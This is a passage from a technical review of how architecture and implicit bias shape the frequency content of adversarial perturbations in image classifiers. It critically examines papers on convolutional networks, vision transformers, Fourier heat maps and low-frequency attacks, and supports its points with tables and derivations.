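| ResNet-50, 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0 | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2 | 40.7 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50, 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4 | 28.1 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-50, 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7 | 26.6 | 3.6 |
| ViT-B/16, 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7 | 32.5 | 90.6 |
| ViT-B/16, 1.2 | 2.77 | 97.9 | 22.6 | 91.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 1.0 | 3.18 | 98.1 | 21.7 | 92.6 |
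| ViT-B/16, 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0 | 17.3 | 90.6 |

Within each model, accuracy under PGD was lower at higher ratios. Chang and colleagues relate this to Madry and colleagues' argument that classifying adversarial examples correctly requires a more complex decision boundary. Accuracy on other test sets rose with the ratio. ResNet-50's average accuracy over CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set rose from 90.7% at setting 1.0 to 92.1% at 0.7.

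The ratio does not predict robustness across models. An unmodified ResNet-101 had a ratio of only 0.57, but its accuracy under PGD was 33.9%, lower than that of ResNet-50. Smoother units may also give PGD more useful gradients, so part of the fall in accuracy could come from a stronger attack. BIM takes several steps but left ResNet-50 with 88.3% accuracy, whereas single-step FGSM reduced it to 53.9%. BIM evidently missed many successful perturbations, so these accuracies are upper limits on robustness.

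Chang and colleagues also say that models with a stronger simplicity bias are more robust to transfer attacks, which use perturbations computed on a different model. But their transfer experiments varied the model that produced the perturbations and kept the target fixed. When they smoothed ResNet-50, its PGD perturbations became slightly more effective against ResNet-101, whose accuracy under attack fell from 55.3% to 53.5%.

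## Small nonlinear networks trained on CIFAR-10

A ReLU between two convolutions breaks the frequency-by-frequency calculation that leads to the Fourier-ℓ1 penalty. It acts on each pixel separately, so it can create frequencies absent from its input. For example, it turns the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), which contains the constant and alternating patterns at equal strength. The layers no longer multiply out to a single β, so the input gradient can differ from image to image.

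Part of the theory still holds for nonlinear networks. Lyu and Li showed that the weights of ReLU networks without constant terms approach the direction of a stationary point of the small-weights problem, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) applies this result to two-layer networks in which both layers train. But predicting perturbations also requires knowing what function of the image the weights compute, and researchers have worked this out only in special cases.

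Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) solved one such case in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*. They studied two-layer fully connected networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, and assumed that the training examples are nearly orthogonal. Gradient flow then converges to a network of rank at most two, whose decision boundary is linear and approximately maximises the margin. The result shows no preference for particular frequencies because the network is fully connected. Photographs also violate the orthogonality assumption, since most of them share strong low frequencies.

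### One ReLU after the convolutions

Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, found a nonlinear network in which the Fourier-ℓ1 norm reappears. The network has several parallel branches. Each branch passes the image through L − 2 circular convolutions and then through a fully connected layer, which together compute a single number β_j·x. A ReLU and an output weight v_j follow:

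$$\text{score}=\sum_j v_j\,\max(0,\ \beta_j\cdot x).$$

The training objective includes weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights of the last two layers, and a limit on the combined size of the filters in each branch. Ergen and Pilanci proved that, with enough branches, the best network minimises the training loss plus a multiple of

$$\sum_j |v_j|\,\|\hat\beta_j\|_1 .$$

For a training set of m examples, m + 1 branches are always enough.

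Everything before the ReLU is linear, so the penalty arises in the same way as for a two-layer linear network. It is an ℓ1 norm at every depth, whereas the implicit penalty of deep linear networks is ℓ_(2/L). They differ because Ergen and Pilanci limit the size of the filters' product instead of penalising each filter, which treats the whole chain as a single filter.

A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so a perturbation of Fourier-ℓ∞ size ε changes the score by at most ε times the sum above. An image with score s is therefore guaranteed to keep its label under every Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than |s| divided by that sum. The corresponding bound is exact for a linear network with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. In these nonlinear networks, the bound may be far smaller than the perturbation needed to change the label, because inactive branches and branches that cancel each other enlarge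 the sum without making the score more sensitive. The best network under this penalty is therefore not necessarily the most robust one.

Weight decay adds an explicit penalty on large weights to the training objective, so a theorem can describe the optimal network without considering how training finds it. Without weight decay, the preference for small weights comes from gradient descent itself. This implicit preference emerges fully only as the loss tends to zero, and it can depend on the starting weights. Training may also stop at a stationary point that is not optimal. Ergen and Pilanci's theorem does not show that gradient descent without a penalty would reach the same network. Even with the penalty, reaching the optimum depended on the number of branches. When they trained a three-layer network on six random examples with stochastic gradient descent, only one of five runs reached the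 optimum with five branches, while all five did with 15.

The theorem also assumes, without stating it, that filters are full-width. Its proof lets every Fourier coefficient of a filter vary freely, which shorter filters don't allow. For linear networks with one-pixel filters, Jagadeesan and colleagues derived an ℓ2 penalty instead. Ergen and Pilanci used three-entry filters and still report that training reached the optimum of the ℓ1 problem, which such short filters should usually miss. They plotted the total objective, in which a small difference in the penalty would be hard to see.

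The position of the ReLU matters just as much. When a ReLU directly follows the convolution and the network then averages over all positions, Ergen and Pilanci's equivalent penalty is a sum of ℓ2 norms, one per filter, which does not involve frequencies. With two ReLU layers, the penalty is a sum of Frobenius norms. The Fourier penalty thus appears only when all the convolutions come before the nonlinearity, and image classifiers are not built that way.

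Ergen and Pilanci suggest that their result helps explain a bias of convolutional networks towards textures and low frequencies. But the ℓ1 penalty treats low and high frequencies equally, and Rahaman and colleagues, whom they cite for the low-frequency bias, studied response frequency rather than image frequency.

### Four ways to connect the layers

These theorems do not cover ordinary convolutional networks with short filters and several ReLU layers, so the frequency bias of these networks has to be measured. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, measured it on CIFAR-10 and other small images. An earlier preprint by the same group, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, has more detailed tables. The group hypothesizes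 that convolution with short filters biases a network towards high image frequencies, and that its adversarial perturbations are therefore high-frequency too.

They compared four architectures:

- Fully connected networks had 3,072 units in each hidden layer.
- Full-width convolutional networks had 32 channels.
- Bounded-width convolutional networks also had 32 channels.
- Locally connected networks had short filters and 32 channels, but a separate set of weights at each position.

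Each type of network had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLU units. The group trained each network for at least 40 epochs, tuned only the learning rate, and kept the epoch with the highest accuracy. The linear networks classified between 35% and 41% of test images correctly. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the accuracies were 52% for the fully connected and full-width networks, 54% for the locally connected one and 63% for the bounded-width one.

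For linear networks, they multiplied out the layers to get β, and for ReLU networks they used the input gradient. They attacked every test image, mainly using PGD with 1,000 steps and a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They also used PGD under ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They then compared the average spectrum of β with that of the perturbations.

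The theorems about linear networks do not strictly apply to these experiments because they assume linearly separable data, and a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs is very unlikely to separate 50,000 photographs into ten classes. When the data are not separable, the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest at a finite predictor, which every linear architecture in the comparison can express. With unlimited training, the architectures should therefore all end at essentially the same β. Their spectra differ because each architecture reaches some predictors sooner than others, and early stopping preserves these differences.

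### Sparse spectra and high-frequency spectra

The full-width networks behaved as the theory of linear networks suggests. Their β had fewer strong frequencies than that of the fully connected networks, and the difference grew with depth. The perturbation spectra showed the same pattern, and so did the ReLU networks.

The table gives the preprint's average norms for the linear networks, where δ̂ is the spectrum of the PGD perturbation. The ratio in the fifth column is larger when β's energy is spread over more frequencies.

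| Linear network | Hidden layers | ‖β̂‖₁ | ‖β̂‖₂ | Ratio | ‖δ̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 2232 | 547 | 4.1 | 506 |
| Full-width | 1 | 1598 | 545 | 2.9 | 376 |
| Bounded-width | 1 | 2623 | 501 | 5.2 | 556 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 2168 | 554 | 3.9 | 504 |
| Full-width | 3 | 1418 | 523 | 2.7 | 265 |
| Bounded-width | 3 | 2392 | 499 | 4.8 | 550 |

Only the full-width convolutional networks have a smaller ‖β̂‖₁ than the fully connected ones, although the caption to these numbers attributes this to convolutional models in general. The bounded-width networks have a larger norm than the fully connected ones, by 18% with one hidden layer and 10% with three, although the reported spreads overlap. The caption for the ReLU networks has the same problem. It attributes perturbations of smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norm to both types of convolutional network, but the values are 405 for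 full-width, 534 for fully connected and 665 for bounded-width networks. In the main text, Ortega Caro and colleagues do write that the bounded-width β is no sparser than the full-width one.

Under Jagadeesan and colleagues' penalties, a linear network with small filters falls between the two extremes, closer to the fully connected one. In the measured networks, β is less sparse in frequency than at either extreme, so short filters do not make it sparse in frequency on CIFAR-10.

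Bounded-width convolutions, which use short filters, seem to shift energy towards higher frequencies. Caro and colleagues measured the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies, on five data sets and averaged it over depths and over linear and ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it was higher for bounded-width than for full-width networks, both in β and in the perturbations. Locally connected networks with filters of the same size had clearly different values, and in the preprint they had less energy at high frequencies, especially with three hidden layers. The shift therefore depends on sharing weights between positions as well as on short filters.

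MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, were exceptions. In the preprint, the perturbation spectra of all the linear networks trained on MNIST looked alike. The group attributes this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in these images. The effect therefore depends on both architecture and data, and the published abstract goes too far in describing it as independent of the training data set.

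In another experiment, Caro and colleagues varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They calculated the share of β's energy outside a central band of low frequencies, averaged over five models. The share fell steadily as the filters widened, and the trend was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. They also present this as evidence about attacks, but the caption of their plot describes only β.

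### How closely perturbations follow the predictor

If the architecture shapes β and β shapes the perturbations, the spectra of β and the perturbations should resemble each other. Ortega Caro and colleagues measured this resemblance with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlations range from 0.24 for the linear locally connected network to 0.50 for the deep fully connected network with ReLU units. The theory applies most directly to the full-width linear networks, which score 0.28 with one hidden layer and 0.27 with three. The corresponding fully connected networks score higher, at 0.35 and 0.34.

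They had expected perturbations proportional to β in the linear case. They attribute the low values to attackers needing only some of the directions in β, because a successful attack requires only a minimal change. This explanation does not fit PGD well, because PGD uses a fixed perturbation budget to raise the loss as far as it can.

A simpler explanation is that the perturbation is exactly proportional to β only for an ℓ2 attack on a two-class linear model. A pixel-ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of β's entries, and taking signs changes the spectrum. For the predictor (5, 3, 1, 3)/44, which has three active frequencies, the best pixel-ℓ∞ perturbation is uniform darkening, which has only one. With ten classes, the attack also has to use the difference between two classes' predictors, and the pair depends on the image. The low correlations are therefore not evidence against the hypothesis,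 but β leaves much of the perturbation's spectrum unexplained.

### The uncertainty principle

Caro and colleagues explain the shift towards high frequencies with a theorem that shrinking every filter in a linear network concentrates more of β's energy in high frequencies. The proof starts from the uncertainty principle, by which a vector that occupies few pixels must contain many frequencies. The principle is correct, but the theorem does not follow from it.

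The uncertainty principle sets a minimum on the energy a short filter must have outside any band of frequencies, and this minimum is the same for low and high bands of equal width. Short filters must therefore spread their energy, but not necessarily towards high frequencies. For example, a filter that averages two neighbouring pixels favours low frequencies, while one that subtracts them has the same width but favours high frequencies. Alternating the signs of pixels and weights exchanges low and high frequencies, which also shows that filter width alone cannot make a linear network prefer either.

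The next step, from single filters to β, also fails. The main text of the preprint uses the inequality

$$\|\hat\beta\|_2\ \le\ \prod_l \|\hat w_l\|_2 ,$$

which limits the total energy of β but does not locate it in the spectrum. The appendix goes further and claims that the low-frequency share of β is at most the product of the filters' low-frequency shares, measuring each share as a ratio of Euclidean lengths. One-pixel filters are a counterexample. On four pixels, the filter (1, 0, 0, 0) has four equal Fourier coefficients, so the constant pattern has a share of one half. Two such filters in a row give (1, 0, 0, 0) again, with the same share of one half, but the claimed limit is one quarter. Stacking these filters copies the image however many there are.

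The theorem also defines β as the product of the convolutional filters, leaving out the final, fully connected layer. In Gunasekar and colleagues' network, that layer has a weight for every position, so it can strengthen or weaken any frequency the filters let through.

The measured shift therefore needs another cause. ReLU units alone cannot explain it, because linear networks with short filters showed it too. The images are the most likely source, as the MNIST exception suggests. One possible mechanism involves the high frequencies in photographs, which are weak. In a full-width linear network, each frequency has its own weights, and the weights for weak frequencies grow slowly. A three-pixel filter has only a few weights, which together determine how strongly whole bands of frequencies pass through. Weak evidence at many high frequencies could therefore add up and change those weights,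 which would then amplify the whole band. Locally connected layers could not combine evidence from different positions in this way. This mechanism would fit the results, but the experiments do not isolate it.

### Hidden shortcuts

Caro and colleagues also tested the bias by hiding a signal in the images. For each of the ten classes, they drew one random pattern and added it to the Fourier coefficients of every training and test image in that class. People cannot see the pattern, but a network that learns to use it can predict the label.

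In the preprint's version, each pattern occupied a random 20% or 10% of the frequencies. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, for networks trained on the original and the altered images.

| Network | No shortcut | 20% of frequencies | 10% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
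| Full-width, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Full-width, ReLU | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| Bounded-width, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Bounded-width, ReLU | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that both types of convolutional network are biased towards sparse frequencies. The full-width results support this, because those networks used the sparser shortcut better, with and without ReLU units, even though going from 20% to 10% halves the shortcut's average energy. The bounded-width networks reached the highest accuracies, but like the fully connected networks, they did slightly worse when the shortcut became sparser. They evidently found the signal well for some reason other than its sparsity.

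The published version puts the shortcut in a ring of low (10% to 20% of the maximum frequency), medium (40% to 50%) or high (80% to 90%) frequencies. All the networks in this test are linear. The fully connected rows come from the preprint.

| Linear network | Hidden layers | No shortcut | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 41 | 99.78 | 41.45 | 41.38 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 41 | 100 | 46.37 | 41.21 |
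| Full-width | 1 | 39.8 | 100 | 41.03 | 41.38 |
| Full-width | 3 | 40.1 | 100 | 39.80 | 40.97 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7 | 100 | 44.39 | 46.23 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2 | 100 | 47.36 | 54.73 |
| Bounded-width | 1 | 41.8 | 100 | 49.99 | 53.60 |
| Bounded-width | 3 | 42.5 | 100 | 94.17 | 98.47 |

With the high-frequency shortcut, the three-layer bounded-width network reached 98.47%, while the three-layer full-width network reached only 40.97%, about the same as without any shortcut. This is the clearest difference between architectures in the comparison. Most of the difference requires depth, since the bounded-width network with one hidden layer reached only 53.60%. Caro and colleagues report average gains across the medium and high columns of 1.5% for full-width, about 31% for bounded-width and about 13% for locally connected networks. The table supports the bounded-width figure,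 but the average gains in percentage points are 0.8 for full-width and 6.7 for locally connected networks.

Accuracies in different columns are not comparable because the group scaled the signal separately for each ring. The high-frequency signal was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to match how weak high frequencies are in photographs and to make the task as hard as possible.

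The predictor that scored 98.47% is linear, so the fully connected and full-width networks could have expressed it too, but they had not found it when training stopped. Implicit bias in the strict sense is a preference among solutions that fit the data, whereas this experiment measures which solutions a network finds quickly. That is still a property of the architecture, and it may matter more in practice than behavior in the limit of infinite training. But the experiment does not confirm the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, and the results in the second table do not extend to nonlinear networks, as the published discussion suggests. Only the random-mask version included ReLU units.

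### Vision transformers

If short convolutions cause high-frequency perturbations, vision transformers should have fewer of them, because they do not slide a filter across the image. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, to test accuracies of 78% to 80%, and compared them with a ResNet18 whose training they stopped at about 80%. Under the same PGD attack, the perturbations for all three transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet, and their frequencies were higher when the patches were smaller.

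Early stopping probably did not favour the transformers. In a separate experiment, the perturbations for a ResNet18 moved from low to high frequencies and shrank as training continued, so a fully trained ResNet would probably have differed more. The group connects this movement to the frequency principle, but that principle concerns response frequency.

The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a convolution with a large stride. Ortega Caro and colleagues replaced it with a layer that has separate weights for each patch. The perturbations shifted to still lower frequencies at every patch size, although accuracy fell by about four points in two of the three cases. This change alters only the weight sharing in one layer, so it is a better-controlled test than comparing a transformer with a ResNet.

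Caro and colleagues extended the comparison to pretrained ImageNet models. The half-power frequency of the perturbations was highest for purely convolutional networks and lower for transformers with larger patches. Hybrids of the two and networks that apply fully connected layers to patches fell in between. Such models usually differ in training recipe too, so architecture may not explain all of the difference.

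Other studies mostly agree that attacks on transformers rely more on low frequencies:

- *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports that transformers are more vulnerable to attacks on the phase and magnitude of Fourier coefficients, which mainly change low frequencies. Convolutional networks are more vulnerable to attacks on pixels, which mainly change high ones.
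- *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks on three transformers worked mostly through low and middle frequencies.
- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that transformers withstand high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks do, and that adding convolutional blocks reduces this advantage.

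The last of these studies also shows how limited the advantage is. It filtered PGD perturbations before adding them to the images. At the largest budget, the transformer ViT-B/16 kept 49.6% accuracy against only the low frequencies of the perturbation and 21.9% against only the high ones, so high frequencies did more damage even to a transformer. A hybrid model, T2T-ViT-14, kept 74.3% against the low frequencies and 1.4% against the high ones. Both models fell to 0% against the unfiltered attack.

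*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) contradicts the general pattern. It reports perturbations concentrated at low frequencies for two convolutional networks and spread over almost the whole spectrum for a transformer. The study used a cosine transform instead of the Fourier transform, and its attack was DeepFool, which looks for a perturbation just large enough to change the answer. The choice of attack could explain part of the disagreement, since PGD under a pixel-ℓ∞ limit tends to push pixels to their limits and produces sharp edges. But the preprint's results for its small networks were similar under ℓ2 attacks, so the conflict remains unresolved.

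### Vulnerable at every frequency

In the preprint, PGD with a pixel-ℓ∞ size of 8/255 succeeded 100% of the time against the ResNet18 and every linear and ReLU network in the four-way comparison, and at least 99.7% of the time against every transformer. Changing the architecture altered which frequencies the perturbations contained, but the attacks still almost always succeeded. The preprint's abstract says that larger filters or transformers reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The published abstract omits this remark.

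The networks may still differ slightly in robustness at smaller budgets, since an attack that always succeeds cannot rank them. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation in several norms would show any such differences. The Brendel–Bethge attacks produce these perturbations, but the paper reports the results as average spectra. None of the attacks constrained the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, so the advantage that norm duality predicts for full-width networks under that norm remains untested on these networks, even though the same theorem motivated the experiments.

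*Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (Basile, Karantzas and colleagues, 2023), later work involving one member of the group, measured the link between bias and perturbations image by image. For each image, it learned a sparse filter that keeps only the frequencies a trained network needs to classify the image correctly, and a second filter that keeps only those needed for the wrong answer on the attacked version. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two sets of filters was between 0.60 and 0.66 on a measure that detects nonlinear relationships. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.49, with large variation between images. A ResNet-18 and a transformer gave similar results on ten ImageNet classes.

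These correlations may instead arise because the attacked image is almost identical to the original, so both filters operate on nearly the same content. Images with unusual spectra would then produce similar pairs of filters under any architecture. The transformer's correlations were nearly as high as the ResNet's, so the measure does not isolate an effect of convolution. In the same study, PGD fooled the ResNet-20 on 68.6% of images at a perturbation size of 1/255 and on 99.8% at 3/255.

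Implicit bias may make a network vulnerable even without convolution. Basile and colleagues cite *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for the finding that the bias of ReLU networks can help them generalise while making them less robust. If fully connected networks are fragile for this reason, removing high frequencies from the perturbations would not make a classifier safe.

Comparisons between larger models give similar results. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) finds that only models with no high-frequency bias reach the highest adversarial robustness. But it rejects a general connection between this bias and robustness, because robustness varies so much among models with little of the bias. Avoiding high frequencies may be necessary for strong robustness, but it is not sufficient.

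Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether the frequencies a network relies on affect its robustness. Convolutional networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex are more robust than ordinary ones. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98). They then steered ordinary networks towards that band by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The networks did not become more robust, and some became less so. Steering them towards low frequencies brought modest gains in robustness, even though it changed the spectrum of the perturbations far more than matching the visual cortex had.

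## Deep image classifiers attacked in the Fourier domain

Corollary 2 covers only two-layer linear networks with full-width filters. If its prediction extended to deep networks, a convolutional classifier would be unusually easy to fool with a single wave and unusually hard to fool with perturbations whose strength is limited at every frequency.

A network with a small margin is easy to fool with any perturbation, so a fair test compares it with a non-convolutional network of equal ℓ2 margin. Dividing by the size of the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation has the same effect. If ε denotes the size of the smallest successful perturbation in each norm, a linear predictor satisfies

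$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{Fourier-}\ell_\infty}}{\varepsilon_{\ell_2}}=\frac{\|\beta\|_2}{\|\hat\beta\|_1},\qquad \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{Fourier-}\ell_1}}{\varepsilon_{\ell_2}}=\frac{\|\beta\|_2}{\|\hat\beta\|_\infty}.$$

Concentrating β in fewer frequencies raises the Fourier-ℓ∞ ratio and lowers the Fourier-ℓ1 ratio. For the image (5, 3, 1, 3), both ratios are 1 for the two-layer convolutional network. For the fully connected network, the Fourier-ℓ∞ ratio is 0.66 and the Fourier-ℓ1 ratio is 1.11.

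### One wave for every image

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) describes the single Fourier attack, which adds the same wave to every image. The attacker adds the wave to every colour channel and clips the pixels to the valid range. To choose the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, the attacker tries each pair on a batch of images and counts how often the predicted label changes. This search requires only the predicted labels, not the network's weights, scores or training data.

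They trained four kinds of convolutional network on five sets of small images. The pixel-ℓ∞ limit was 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 30/255 for the other sets. The table gives the fooling rate (the percentage of images whose predicted label changed), first for random noise within the limit and then for the best wave.

| Data set | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
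| MNIST | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
| SVHN | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the wave changed between 51% and 82% of predictions, while the noise changed at most 8%. The wave had a slight advantage because uniform noise over the permitted range is about 18% shorter in Euclidean length than a wave with the same peak, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap. No wave had much effect on three of the four networks trained on MNIST. VGG on SVHN changed none of its predictions, as would happen if it gave every image the same label.

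On ImageNet, a single Fourier wave, used for all images and all four networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet), changed 35% to 50% of predictions at a perturbation size of 10/255 and 62% to 76% at 20/255. Random noise changed at most 12% and 20%, respectively. Universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had optimised on training images changed more predictions than the wave at 10/255, between 46% and 65%.

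Tsuzuku and Sato also changed one pixel at a time by the full range, which changed almost no predictions. On a 32 by 32 image, a wave with a peak of 10/255 has a Euclidean length of 0.89 per colour channel, and the one-pixel change has a length of at most 1. These networks are therefore much more sensitive to a single wave than to a one-pixel change of similar length. A linear predictor with few active frequencies would behave the same way, since it spreads its weight over many pixels.

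The most relevant control was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. In most cases it was not highly sensitive to any frequency, and it resisted the waves better than the convolutional networks did. This agrees with the linear prediction. But Tsuzuku and Sato did not match the networks' margins, so the convolutional networks might have been more vulnerable to perturbations of every kind.

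### Linear algebra or training

Tsuzuku and Sato's explanation does not involve training. Because a circular convolution multiplies each wave by a number, the singular vectors of its matrix can always be chosen to be waves, whatever the filter weights are. With several channels, each singular vector is a wave multiplied by a mixture of channels. They proved that this also holds for stacks of linear convolutions, layers with normalisation at test time, and stacks with a skip connection.

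A layer with stride s mixes waves that look identical after subsampling, so each singular vector combines up to s² of them (four for a stride of 2). The perturbation of a given Euclidean length that changes the hidden layer most is therefore a single wave or a combination of a few.

The implicit-bias explanation concerns β and depends on training. The two accounts differ in what they leave open:

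| | Linear algebra of convolution | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| What waves affect most | Hidden layers | The score |
| Holds before training | Yes | No |
| Filter width | Any | Full width |
| Number of frequencies with a strong effect | Depends on the weights | Few |

A perturbation can strongly affect a hidden layer without changing the score. Even before training, the filter (0, 1, 0, 1) doubles the constant and alternating patterns and removes the slow cycle. But if the last layer is (1, −1, 1, −1), the constant pattern does not change the score. The singular vectors also don't show how unequal the responses are. A filter that copies its input responds equally to all directions, so waves are no more effective than any other perturbation. For waves to be more effective, training still has to make some frequencies matter more than others.

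Short filters restrict how a layer's response can vary with frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3×3 convolutional layers on 32×32 inputs to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, and the layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. This fits the finding that the deep networks were sensitive to broad bands of frequencies, which contained hundreds of effective waves. It also fits the analysis by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which two-pixel filters can favour a band but not a single frequency. The theorem on full-width filters would instead lead one to expect sensitivity to isolated frequencies.

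Under both accounts, a fully connected network should resist wave perturbations better than a convolutional one, so using it as a control cannot distinguish between the two accounts. An untrained convolutional network would be a more informative control, because its hidden layers already have waves as singular vectors but gradient descent has not yet shaped its β.

They attribute the lower fooling rates of LeNet and DenseNet to max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region and mixes frequencies. This explanation is doubtful because VGG networks also use max pooling.

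### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used a Fourier heat map to show how well a network withstands each wave. For each pair of frequencies, they built a real wave of Euclidean length 1, scaled it to a fixed size, gave it a random sign and added it to each colour channel of the test images. The colour of each point on the map shows the network's error rate under one wave, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

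For a linear predictor, a wave of length v at frequency k changes the score by at most √2 v|β̂_k|. The heat map would therefore roughly show |β̂|, and a Fourier-sparse predictor would have high error at a few points and low error elsewhere. By contrast, an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet were both highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies.

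The waves were strong, however. On CIFAR-10 they had length 4, a typical change of about 32/255 per pixel, and on ImageNet they had length 15.7, or about 18/255 for images 224 pixels wide. Waves this strong can cause many errors even at frequencies to which the network is only moderately sensitive. The maps therefore rule out a network that ignores most frequencies, but they may not show large differences in its sensitivity to the frequencies it uses.

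Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoided choosing a perturbation size by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which measures the response to arbitrarily small waves. They found that networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies. These frequencies depended on the data set and training method as well as the architecture, so convolution alone does not determine which frequencies matter.

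In their heat maps for CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made the network much more robust at higher frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had the same effect. They confirmed this with random noise of length 8 restricted to a band of frequencies. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two, but it did far worse in high-frequency bands.

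The same exchange appeared with common image corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 |

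Fog and contrast changes mainly alter low frequencies, while noise contains relatively more high ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. This shows that the training method can change a network's sensitivity to frequencies while the architecture stays the same. Norm duality for convolutional networks does not imply any of this, because it treats all frequencies alike.

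A heat map also does not predict the response to every perturbation with a given spectrum. Training a network on random noise with the average spectrum of fog improved its heat map at low frequencies but lowered its accuracy on images with the most severe fog from 74% to 46%. Fog is not random noise, and the heat map measures the response to only one wave at a time.

### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

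Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, compared random and optimised perturbations of ImageNet images on a ResNet-50. They used the discrete cosine transform, a real-valued relative of the Fourier transform, to restrict perturbations to the lowest frequencies. Random noise fooled the network most often when it occupied the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which is 1/64 of all dimensions, and least often when it was spread over all frequencies.

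The ranking was reversed for optimised perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small successful perturbation, fooled the network on every image both with and without the restriction to 1/64 of the dimensions. But the restricted perturbations were about 1.6 times as long, with a mean squared size of 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 2.78 × 10⁻⁵. With 1/1024 of the dimensions, the attack succeeded on only 56% of images.

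The two results are consistent if the network is roughly linear near each image. The smallest successful perturbation within a set of frequencies is then inversely proportional to the norm of the input gradient's component in that set. A factor of 1.6 means that 1/64 of the dimensions contain about 40% of the gradient's energy. Random noise in those dimensions therefore changes the score about five times as much as noise of equal norm spread over all frequencies. An optimised attack can also use the other 60%, so restricting it to low frequencies weakens it. The gradient is concentrated at low frequencies, but so are photographs, and without a non-convolutional network for comparison the experiment cannot show whether the convolutional architecture or the photographs are responsible.

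Restricting perturbations to low frequencies also helps attackers who can only query a network. In the boundary attack, which needs only predicted labels, it cut the number of queries about fourfold.

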